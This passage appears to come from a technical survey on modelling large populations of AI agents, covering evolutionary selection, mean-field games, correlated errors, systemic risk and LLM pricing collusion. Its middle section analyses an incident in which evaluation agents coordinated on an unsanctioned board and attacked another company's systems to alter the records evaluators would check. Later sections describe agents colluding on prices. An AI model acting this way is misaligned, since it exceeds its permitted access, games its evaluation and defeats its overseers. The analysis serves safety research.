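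| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points under fines, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral control, so selection may not account for the whole rise under fines. The rise in the control could be due to chance, since there were only ten runs, or to the rewriting. Compared with the control, selection clearly raised accuracy under fines and lowered both accuracy and token use under the token charge. It did not clearly raise token use under fines.

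Accuracy fell even though the token charge did not reward wrong answers. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, so prompts that saved tokens, such as "You are a silent calculator", also produced mistakes. A model of selection that tracks only the trait being charged for, here token use, would not predict the fall in accuracy.

Pilgrim and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes had no such control. In that experiment, cooperation rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, but some of the change may have come from how new agents wrote their strategies.

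### How far the analogy with biology goes

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in success that depend on the variation. Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development can meet these conditions, but argue that the way it meets them makes the analogy with natural selection weak.

Inheritance is looser among AI agents than in most organisms. In Willis and colleagues' experiment, a user inherits a model and an instruction but gets a new program. Pilgrim's agents inherit text rewritten by another model. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors, so a successful feature can spread across unrelated products. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection has less effect when lines of descent mix this much.

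Engineers often introduce variation deliberately and can predict some of its effects, though a new model may differ from the old one in thousands of ways at once. The replicator equation only redistributes shares among existing types, so it can describe a population between releases but not predict what the next release will add.

People also do much of the selecting. Boudry and Friederich compare this with domestication, in which breeders can favour docile animals, and conclude that even fierce market competition need not produce selfish AI. They agree that AI systems which copied themselves without human control would be dangerous. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object that controlled breeding can also go wrong, because developers can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog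 breeders also selected visible traits for millennia without understanding genetics, though he accepts that selecting this way carries some risk.

The selection experiments suggest another weakness in the domestication argument. Domestication works well when a bad trait harms the breeder. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, every user deliberately chooses an assistant and does better by switching to a more selfish one, but most of the harm falls on other users. In Pilgrim's token market, selection did not depend on whether answers were correct. Human control over selection therefore does not guarantee a good result. A modeller has to know who chooses the agents, what those choosers measure, and who is harmed by what they leave out.

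## Very large populations and mean-field games

The replicator equation simplifies a large population by tracking the share of each type instead of each individual, but its agents only copy one another. An agent that schedules computing jobs or picks delivery routes also plans ahead, and its best plan depends on what all the others will do. A mean-field game models a very large population of such planners.

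### From pairs to a distribution

A population of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs, and a population of a million contains about 500 billion. The larger problem is that an agent's best action can depend on what all the others do at once. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* that the number of joint situations grows exponentially with the population, so nobody can model all the agents jointly.

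An agent's results often depend only on how many others do something, not on which ones. For example, a rate-limited service slows down as total demand rises, whoever sends the requests. In such cases, the modeller can replace the individuals with the distribution of agents across situations and actions, and model one representative agent responding to it. A single agent in a huge population cannot noticeably shift this distribution, so the representative agent faces an ordinary planning problem with no opponents.

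Even the distribution can contain more detail than the agents need. Makkar and colleagues describe a delivery network with 25 origin-destination pairs and 16 routes for each, so there are 400 shares to track. But travel times depend only on the traffic on the network's 56 links, so the agents need only those 56 traffic levels.

The modeller cannot choose the distribution freely, because the agents' own behaviour produces it. A mean-field equilibrium is therefore a strategy *s* and a distribution μ that meet two conditions:

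- *s* is the best strategy for an agent that faces μ.
- μ is the distribution that arises when everyone follows *s*.

Together these make μ a fixed point, meaning that the best strategy against μ generates the distribution μ again.

The definition also suggests searching for an equilibrium by guessing a distribution and repeating those steps until the distribution stops changing. It may never stop changing, for example if every agent avoids the server that was crowded yesterday and the crowd moves to another server today. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the equilibrium is unique when agents prefer to avoid crowds in a precise mathematical sense, and the search then converges if each new guess moves only part of the way from the old guess to the newly computed distribution.

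### Pigou's two roads

In a standard example named after the economist Arthur Pigou, many drivers choose between two roads. The narrow road takes *m* hours, where *m* is the share of drivers who use it. The wide road always takes one hour.

If the drivers expect *m* = 0.6, they expect the narrow road to take 0.6 hours. Every driver would then choose it, making *m* = 1 and contradicting the expectation. The same happens for any expected value below 1. At *m* = 1 both roads take an hour and no driver gains by switching, so this is the only equilibrium.

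A planner who could assign drivers to roads would minimise the average time,

*m* × *m* + (1 − *m*) × 1.

The average travel time is lowest at *m* = 1/2, where half the drivers take 30 minutes and the other half take an hour, for an average of 45 minutes. Choosing one strategy for a whole population in this way is called mean-field control. The average trip at equilibrium takes 4/3 as long as under the planner's solution, a ratio known as the price of anarchy. Drivers don't reach the better outcome by themselves because a driver who leaves the crowded narrow road saves time for everyone still on it but not for itself.

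### How large the population has to be

Real populations are finite, so the modeller needs to know how wrong the limit is. The main result is that if each of *n* agents follows the mean-field equilibrium strategy, they are at an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε shrinking in proportion to 1/√*n*. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, credit Huang, Malhamé and Caines with the first general proof for games that unfold over time. The guarantee has three main conditions:

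- **The agents are interchangeable.** All of them face the same rules, and swapping two agents' positions makes no difference to the rest.
- **Each agent's influence is negligible.** One agent among *n* changes the distribution by about 1/*n*.
- **Small changes in the distribution have small effects.** Payoffs, and the way agents move between situations, must not jump.

The threshold version of the shared service violates the last condition. If the number of agents holding back is one short of the threshold, everyone's payoff drops by 2, however large the group is.

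The square root comes from random variation in the agents' choices. If each of ten agents uses a service with probability 50%, the share that uses it typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 agents, the difference is typically about 1.6 points. The difference shrinks this way only if the agents' choices vary independently, which is doubtful when many of them run on the same model.

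1/√*n* is 0.32 for 10 agents, 0.10 for 100, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. These figures have to be multiplied by a constant that depends on the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* concludes that the guarantee is uninformative for the two to 25 agents in most multi-agent learning benchmarks and becomes informative at around a thousand agents.

The mean-field limit introduces another error by ignoring an agent's own influence. In the shared service, it leaves out what an agent gets back from its own restraint, which is 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

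The constant can be enormous in games with many steps. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) proves that in the worst case, the number of agents needed for a useful approximation doubles with each additional step. Ignoring a constant factor, that is about a million agents for 20 steps and a trillion for 40. This happens when random deviations from the expected distribution grow from one step to the next. The paper also proves that some mean-field games are PPAD-complete, which makes them as hard to solve as general games with a few players.

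Most versions of the guarantee limit only the average gain from deviating, so a few agents in unusual positions could still gain a lot. Djete and Touzi prove that, under stricter conditions, the gain is small for every agent.

### A belief threshold for joining an attack

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Of the 1,206 agents recorded as using the board, 684 joined the attack. OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came with a timeline for each agent, which modellers rarely get.

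Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, uses this timeline to test a mean-field game. Each agent on the board decides whether and when to attack. A passing score is worth 1. The agent believes there is a probability *p* that the evaluators will check how it got its answer and fail it, so its expected score if it doesn't attack is 1 − *p*. An attack might let it alter the record the evaluators would check, but it scores zero if it is caught.

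Graber proves that no agent attacks unless *p* is above

η / (η + ψ + ε*aM*).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- η is the rate at which an attacker expects someone to catch it.
- ψ is the rate at which a single attacker expects to fix its own record.
- *a* measures how fast the attackers together would find a fix that works for everyone.
- ε, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to the benefit for others.
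- *M* is the largest share of the population on the board at one time. The record puts it at 572 out of 1,206, or 0.474.

The formula follows from comparing gains and losses at a single moment. An agent gains *p* on average from fixing its record, which happens at rate ψ. It also counts a benefit of ε*aMp* to the others. At rate η, it loses the 1 − *p* it could have expected anyway. Attacking can be worthwhile only if *p*(ψ + ε*aM*) exceeds (1 − *p*)η, and solving for *p* gives the threshold.

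With η = 0.5, ψ = 1, *a* = 1 and ε = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 1 + 0.237), or about 29%. If every agent thinks a check is less likely than that, none attacks, whatever the others do. Above η/(η + ψ), here 33%, every agent attacks at some point. The population can split only when the perceived likelihood of a check is between 29% and 33%.

These values are not estimates. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs, and Graber found that quite different parameter values fitted the record about equally well.

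The formula also shows what would prevent an attack. If no agent can alter the record, ψ and *a* are zero and the threshold rises to 100%. Graber recommends making the record unalterable, but concedes that this result is close to true by definition, because altering the record is the only reason to attack in the model. Convincing the agents that nobody will check would also work, but it would make the evaluation useless. A higher perceived risk of detection raises the threshold too, but how high that risk must be depends on quantities that evaluators cannot easily measure.

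### Why a rush need not be contagious

For 32 hours, about 22% of the agents on the board were attacking at any given time. On 11 July the share climbed to 92% within about 13 hours. This looks like a bank run, in which each withdrawal gives other customers a stronger reason to withdraw.

Actions that become more attractive as others take them, such as buying a Bach ticket in the concert example, are strategic complements. Actions that become less attractive as others take them, such as driving on Pigou's narrow road, are strategic substitutes. In Graber's simple model, attacking is a substitute at the parameter values that matter. More attackers would find a general fix sooner, so an agent that isn't attacking has more reason to wait for the fix and avoid the risk.

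A rush can still happen if something changes for everyone at once. People on a street open their umbrellas at the same time when it starts to rain, and would do so even if they couldn't see each other. In the incident, attackers posted six discoveries on the board, and these made attacking more useful. In the model, each discovery raises ψ, which lowers the threshold. Agents whose belief lies between the old threshold and the new one then join, even if no other agent's participation encourages them.

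The participation curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Doing so would require comparing agents that had the same news but saw different numbers of attackers. Direct recruitment played some part, since 25 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour were acting on an assignment from another agent.

### Testing the model on the incident

Graber gave the model the times at which the real agents joined the board and stopped running, then searched thousands of parameter settings for the closest match. The simple model got the total number of attackers and the time of the rush about right. None of the 3,454 settings that it could solve produced the long period with a stable minority. The model also had three times too many agents joining in the busiest hour, because all its agents held the same belief and learned everything at the same moment. An S-shaped curve with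 three parameters and no theory behind it fitted cumulative participation better than the model did.

Once it was given the times of the six discoveries, the model could match the total, the timing, the high final share and attackers having more running time left than other agents. It still had no stable minority, and at least 260 agents joined in a single hour.

Letting beliefs vary across the population made the largest difference. In the best-fitting version, Graber divided the agents into nine equal groups with different values of *p*. The two groups most convinced that a check was coming attacked from the start, the two least convinced never did, and the other five joined as discoveries arrived. Delays in learning about the discoveries also spread out the rush but could not produce the stable minority.

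The last version removed the agents' advance knowledge of when discoveries would come. It also set *a* to zero, so the agents no longer affected one another.

| Feature | Record | Simple model | Varied beliefs, no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Share attacking in the stable period | 22% | no stable period | 21% |
| Half of those present attacking (11 July, UTC) | 09:30 | 09:30 | 11:30 |
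| Share attacking near the end | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Attackers' median running time, relative to others' | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

The last version matches every feature within Graber's tolerances except the share near the end. In the record, 565 agents were on the board late on 11 July. Of these, 39 had never attacked, and nine had attacked and then stopped, which the model does not allow.

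The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Graber supplied the discovery times as data and chose the shape of the belief distribution, while the S-curve had neither advantage. The model also has about as many adjustable parameters as features to match, and it was fitted to only one incident. It does imply that about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain there would be a check and a tenth to a fifth did not expect one, which someone with the transcripts could test.

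Graber also acknowledges that the version that best explains participation is not a game, since its agents do not interact. The game was still useful for deriving the thresholds. Its equations also show that the prospect of further discoveries can sustain an attack even when beliefs are too low to have started it, although the incident does not test this.

### Coordinators and major players

None of this explains where the discoveries came from. Graber tried to make the model produce them by assuming that they arrive at a rate proportional to the number of attackers. When the model allowed a single discovery, the discovery typically came 11 hours after the rush it was supposed to cause, and with gradual progress the delay was typically 20 hours. Only attackers can make discoveries in this version, so a discovery cannot start the attack. Agents that expect progress also prefer to let others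 do the risky searching. Even when Graber added a minority that attacked from the beginning, no setting matched the stable period, the total and the timing together.

About a dozen agents made the discoveries, roughly a hundred reproduced them and packaged them for others, and about 700 used the results. METR identified 11 agents as the most important coordinators, and one agent sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board. A mean-field game assumes that removing any one agent changes nothing. That may be true of the 700, but removing one of the dozen could have changed everyone else's options.

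As a remedy, Graber proposes major-player models, which combine a large population of minor agents, each negligible, with one or a few major players whose actions affect everybody. In equilibrium, the minor agents respond optimally to the major player and to their own distribution, their responses produce that distribution, and the major player does as well as it can given how the population behaves. Chance events that affect a major player do not average out, so the whole population's path becomes uncertain.

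Pigou's roads show how much one large player can matter. Suppose a delivery company controls half the drivers and wants to minimise their total travel time. The independent drivers all take the narrow road as long as it is faster. If the company sends all its drivers there too, everyone takes an hour. The company does best to send half its drivers to the wide road, which cuts the narrow road's time to 45 minutes. Its drivers then average 52.5 minutes, and the independent drivers take 45. The company accepts the slower road for some of its drivers because it benefits from the time its other drivers save, whereas an independent driver who took that road would save time only for other people.

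Mathematicians have studied major players since at least 2010, but Graber knows of no model in which the major player's influence is a sudden, permanent public breakthrough that changes when the minor agents act. Graber leaves building one to future work, so the repair is untested on this incident. The repair also requires the modeller to decide who the major players are. A company with a large fleet of agents is easy to identify as one, but the decision was harder on the message board, where at least one agent became an important coordinator only after it had made a discovery.

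## Correlated behaviour, contagion and systemic risk

In a mean-field model, the random choices of many agents average out, which works only if the agents err independently. When they don't, a large population can be as fragile as a small one. Systemic risk is the danger that a whole system, rather than just one of its members, stops working normally. It can arise when similar agents make the same error at the same time, or when agents' actions change something they all react to, such as a price, and so trigger further actions. It can also arise through contagion, in which one agent's failure harms others that depend on it.

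### Why more agents do not average out a shared error

Suppose *N* agents estimate the value of a share. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *N*². There are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the result is

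[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The term divided by *N* approaches zero as the population grows, but ρσ² stays the same. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average when each agent's typical error is $10.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $4.36 | $7.42 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $3.30 | $7.11 |
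| 10,000 | $0.10 | $3.16 | $7.07 |

With a correlation ρ of only 0.1 between agents, going from 100 agents to 10,000 makes their average 14 cents more accurate. The average of *N* such agents is as accurate as the average of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

### How similar the errors of LLM agents are

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran on the same model. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the same formula gives only 1.5 for a million. A market of ten honest agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, so the market did not clearly reduce accuracy, but it showed no benefit either.

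Models from different companies also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures overstate how alike the models' reasoning is, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

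Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tried to separate models' shared habits from sensible reactions to the same facts. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the price gap and subtracted that response. They then measured how closely what was left moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

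The correlation was higher between more capable models, whether capability was measured by users' votes in chatbot comparisons or by scores on a knowledge and reasoning test. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging could not lower it below ρσ², which was 0.010. By the formula, averaging eight such models would lower the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 for eight independent models.

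The reported significance levels overstate the evidence that correlation rises with capability, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The remainder also includes possibly reasonable reactions to trends and analysts' views, so not all of it is error. The floor depends on σ² as well as ρ, so if more capable models have smaller remainders, it could fall even while their correlation rises. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they report a single figure for the floor, which does not show which effect is larger.

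Ross and colleagues also found that two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, and concluded that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlation. But the paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to rule out a company effect. They themselves cite a comparison of more than 350 models that attributed shared wrong answers to shared architectures.

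Mixing model families should reduce correlation that comes from the tendencies of a particular family, but not correlation that comes from shared circumstances. Suppose 40% of σ² comes from tendencies peculiar to a model family, 20% from circumstances that affect every agent, and the rest from individual noise. A large population from one family then has a floor of 0.6σ². Four equally common families with unrelated tendencies lower it to 0.3σ², and adding more families cannot lower it below 0.2σ². The shared circumstances can be mundane. In the market simulation that Ross and colleagues ran, all agents started with similar holdings, so they reached their cash limits at similar times.

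### The same agreement with good and bad information

That simulation had a single asset, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were agents based on the same language model, and they saw a noisy signal of the true value. The rest were "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. With all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced noise traders. Correlated behaviour therefore need not be harmful, because agents that agree on a sound estimate correct the price faster.

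In a second experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed in tone, the agents still did better than noise traders alone. When all eight pieces claimed that the value signal was 25–30% too high, a market of only LLM agents had a tracking error five to seven times that of noise traders alone. The share of trades that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% under mixed commentary to 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the misleading commentary.

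The market was highly stylised, and each condition had only five runs in the first experiment and three in the second. The misleading comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether models follow instructions in what they read. A single gullible agent would have made the same mistake. Measuring how much of the damage came from agents reading the same misinformation would have required a condition in which different agents read different falsehoods.

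### Why principals choose similar agents

Each principal has a reason to use the most capable model, even if everyone would be better off with more variety. Banks faced a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2007–08. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) illustrates it with *N* banks and *N* unrelated kinds of asset. Each kind of asset has a small probability ε of losing so much value that a bank holding only that kind would fail.

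If each of *N* banks holds a different asset, each fails with probability ε and all fail with probability ε*ᴺ*. If every bank spreads its money equally over all the assets, they hold the same portfolio and fail together, with probability *Nᴺ*ε*ᴺ*/*N*!. With five banks and ε = 1%, diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure from one in 100 to about one in 380 million, but raises the risk that all five fail from one in 10 billion to that same figure, a 26-fold increase.

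The example shows that reducing individual risk can raise systemic risk, but it doesn't show that the banks should stop diversifying. Total collapse remains extremely unlikely, and without diversification there is a 5% chance that at least one bank fails. The tiny probabilities depend on the assets being unrelated, an assumption that fails in a crisis.

### Feedback and the flash crash

Agents can destabilise a market even when each of them buys below the true value and sells above it. Suppose a price is $20 below the true value and the agents' combined orders close a fraction *k* of the gap each round, so each gap is (1 − *k*) times the last. At *k* = 0.5, the gap shrinks from $20 to $10 to $5. At *k* = 1.5, the price overshoots but still settles, with gaps of $20, −$10 and $5. At *k* = 2.5, the agents together overreact so strongly that the gaps grow, from $20 to −$30 to $45. In the simulation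 by Ross and colleagues, the model that responded most strongly to gaps tracked the true value best, but this formula implies that stronger responses help only up to a point.

Feedback played a large part in the official account of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the regulators' summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the regulators identified the trigger as a program that an investor used to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

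The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but its own sales helped create that volume. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, were passing contracts back and forth. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If such trading doubled a minute's volume from 50,000 contracts to 100,000, the selling program would double its sales from 4,500 to 9,000, even though no lasting buyer had appeared. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

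Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders found the official account unconvincing and thought the back-and-forth trading might be a distraction from the real cause. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of one of the regulators, stressed that there was no single culprit, because bad news from Europe had already made buyers scarce. Ross and colleagues, who cite an academic reconstruction by Kirilenko and colleagues, describe the crash as algorithms with similar heuristics starting to act in unison. That may fit the high-frequency traders, but the official account also depends on differences between programs. One sold according to volume, others resold within seconds, and others traded on price gaps between markets, so a test of how similar the programs were could have missed the danger.

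### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents can also come to behave alike by reacting to one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, placed 24 copies of a language model in a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a population. With each of the four models tested, the population settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

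When agents based on Llama 3.1 could choose only between the letters Q and M, populations tended to settle on M. The agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is consistent with no preference, but 56.3% of the time by the third. This happened because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with a probability of 85%. After the opposite history, it chose Q with a probability of only 45%. Testing a single agent without any history would not have revealed this bias.

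Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. These committed agents overturned the convention only when their share of the population exceeded a tipping point, or critical mass. In earlier laboratory experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%. For the language models, it ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. In Llama 3.1 populations, the weaker convention collapsed without any committed agents.

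The low figure is not directly comparable with the others because the population was larger, its agents remembered only three encounters, and the time limit was different. The models are now old, and every population consisted of copies of one model choosing between meaningless letters. An agent that would lose money by following a new convention may be less likely to adopt it. The experiment is still good evidence that no single threshold, such as 25%, applies to all LLM populations.

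Agents that agree after a conversation have not necessarily influenced each other, just as the rush to attack Hugging Face did not prove contagion. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, pairs of agents discussed set topics, and their opinions typically moved towards a particular point for each topic, mostly after one round. A bias that both agents share could explain this without any persuasion.

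### Failures that pass along links

Contagion needs a dependency between agents, such as a loan. *Systemic risk* (May and Arinaminpathy, 2009) analyses a simple model of banks that lend to one another. Suppose each bank has assets of 100, including 20 in loans to other banks. It has also borrowed 20 from other banks, and its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, is 4. One bank then loses 30 on its outside investments. The loss uses up its capital and leaves a shortfall of 26, so it cannot repay any of the 20 it borrowed from other banks.

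Suppose a bank fails and the banks that lent to it, each with capital of 4, share a loss of 20 equally. If it borrowed from four banks, each loses 5, so all four fail and may bring down their own lenders. If it borrowed from eight, each loses 2.5 and survives. Smerlak, Stoll and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Systemic Risk*, derive a formula for the number of creditors per bank below which a single shock can spread through the network.

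Adding links to a network can make it less safe. *Bankruptcy Cascades in Interbank Markets* reports a simulation in which more links between banks led to larger cascades, and differences between banks also added to instability. Haldane and May note that extra links dilute each loss but expose more banks if the losses are still large enough to spread. They consider falling asset prices a more important channel of contagion than unpaid loans. When a failing bank sells its assets cheaply, every bank that owns similar assets loses, and the effect grows as more banks fail. Banks may also stop lending to protect themselves, which forces their borrowers to do the same.

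AI agents that owe one another money or work could fail in these ways. False information spreads differently, because a bank's creditors share its loss, but an agent that sends a false statement to eight others passes the whole error to each. Adding links therefore spreads the error without diluting it.

### May's stability criterion

Ecologists have studied a more general version of the problem, in which many things affect one another at once. Suppose *S* species are in balance and each would return to its normal number after a small disturbance if it were alone. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, and the effects are random, with an average of zero and a typical strength of σ relative to the speed at which a species recovers alone. In 1972 Robert May showed that a large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

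σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(*SC*) is above 1. With 100 species and one possible link in ten, about ten others affect each species. Their random effects partly cancel, so together they are about √10 times as strong as one of them. The system is therefore stable only if σ is below 1/√10, or about 0.32. With 400 species and the same share of links, the limit falls to 0.16. A similar square root appeared in the condition for stable learning among many players.

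The same mathematics applies if the "species" are prices, request queues or the activity levels of agents. Haldane and May used the formula, without putting bank data into it, to argue that complexity can destabilise a financial system. They recommended larger reserves for the most connected banks, more variety, and dividing the system into modules to limit how far a failure can spread.

### Random links and fixed responses

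The criterion assumes that links are random, but real networks have structure. In banking, for example, a few large banks are each linked to many small ones. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) extends May's result to interactions with a pattern. With one possible link in ten and a typical strength of 0.5, a random system becomes unstable at 41 species. If all links are between predators and prey, it becomes unstable only at 303, because a rise in prey feeds more predators, which then reduce the prey. If the species in each linked pair either help each other or harm each other, it becomes unstable at 15, because these effects reinforce themselves. Two trading agents that each buy when the other buys resemble this last kind of pair.

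*Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives the general form as σ√(*SC*)(1 + τ) < 1, where τ is the correlation between the effects that two species have on each other. In the example with 100 species, the limit on σ falls from 0.32 to 0.21 if τ is 0.5 and rises to 0.63 if τ is −0.5. A modeller therefore needs to know who helps or harms whom as well as how many links there are. Even this may not be enough to predict stability in nature, because *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (2016) found no link between complexity and stability there.

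These extensions still assume fixed responses. The criterion covers only small disturbances near equilibrium, while a crash or a viral falsehood can push agents into situations where they behave differently. May and Arinaminpathy call fixed lending relations arguably the most serious deficiency of their own model. A threatened bank could stop the cascade by borrowing to cover its losses, but lenders often withdraw in a crisis, which makes the cascade worse. LLM agents can also change whom they deal with, and their principals can switch them off or give them new instructions during a failure.

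The physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on such models before anyone had validated them statistically. In Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, he compared this to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux was more favourable, and considered knowledge of network structure essential for studying risk in banking. Both points apply to AI agents. An operator can use the criteria to help decide what to measure, or to compare two designs under the same assumptions, but not to set a safe number of agents for a real network whose links and responses nobody has measured.

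## Pricing agents, where models give different answers

When AI agents set prices for competing sellers, some experiments end close to the monopoly price, some near the competitive price, and some in bankruptcy after the sellers undercut one another below cost. The same language model can produce these outcomes, so pricing is a hard test of the modelling tools described so far.

### How patience can sustain high prices

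Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and every buyer goes to the cheapest. If the sellers met only once, they would undercut one another until the price reached cost. In a repeated game, they can respond to past prices. For example, each could charge the monopoly price, which maximises their total profit, until someone undercuts it, and then charge cost forever.

Let *M* be the total monopoly profit per round. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a seller gives to profit one round later, so a patient seller has a δ close to 1. A seller that keeps its price high earns *M*/*n* every round, which is worth

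(*M*/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = *M* / (*n*(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts slightly takes almost all of *M* once and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers can sustain cooperation only if their discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Ten sellers need at least 0.9, because each earns only a tenth of the profit by cooperating but could briefly take all of it by undercutting the others.

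The discount factor δ also depends on the time between rounds. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a seller that changes its price daily has a δ of about 0.9999, which in principle is enough to sustain collusion among more than 7,000 sellers if they notice every price cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the argument to sellers that may miss one. If a seller notices a price cut with probability ρ, their formula implies that two sellers of identical products need a δ of at least 1/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.1, the minimum is 0.91, compared with 0.5 when sellers notice every cut.

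High prices can be an equilibrium under these conditions, but they won't necessarily occur, because pricing at cost in every round is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the sellers are.

### The collusion index

Many of the experiments use a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Its products differ slightly, so a seller that undercuts attracts many buyers but not all of them. Seller *i* sells

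*q*ᵢ = exp((2 − *p*ᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − *p*ⱼ)/0.25)),

where *p*ᵢ is its price, the sum runs over all sellers, and the 1 accounts for people who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply. With two sellers, the competitive price, meaning the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is 1.47, and the monopoly price is 1.92.

The formula for the collusion index, the earlier scale from competitive profits (0%) to monopoly profits (100%), uses the sellers' average profit π:

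Δ = (π − π_competitive) / (π_monopoly − π_competitive).

Prices above the monopoly level also reduce profits, so a low index does not necessarily mean low prices.

### Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs repeatedly choose among 15 prices, with a memory of one round. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning settings. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, but across the settings their average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

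At a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 24 years if prices changed every 15 minutes. They also had to try many unprofitable prices along the way. The result showed that simple programs can learn to keep prices high, but left it unclear whether any firm would wait for them to do so.

### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 in the same two-seller market. Each agent received past prices, its own sales and its notes from the previous round. The prompt instructed it to maximise long-run profit, but did not describe demand or mention that its competitor was also an AI agent.

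Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and the other pointed out that a lower price can increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The main findings also held for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning.

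The effect of the prompt seems more robust than the level of collusion. Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, and the first prompt again led to higher prices. Under that prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% under the other.

### Differences in patience and information

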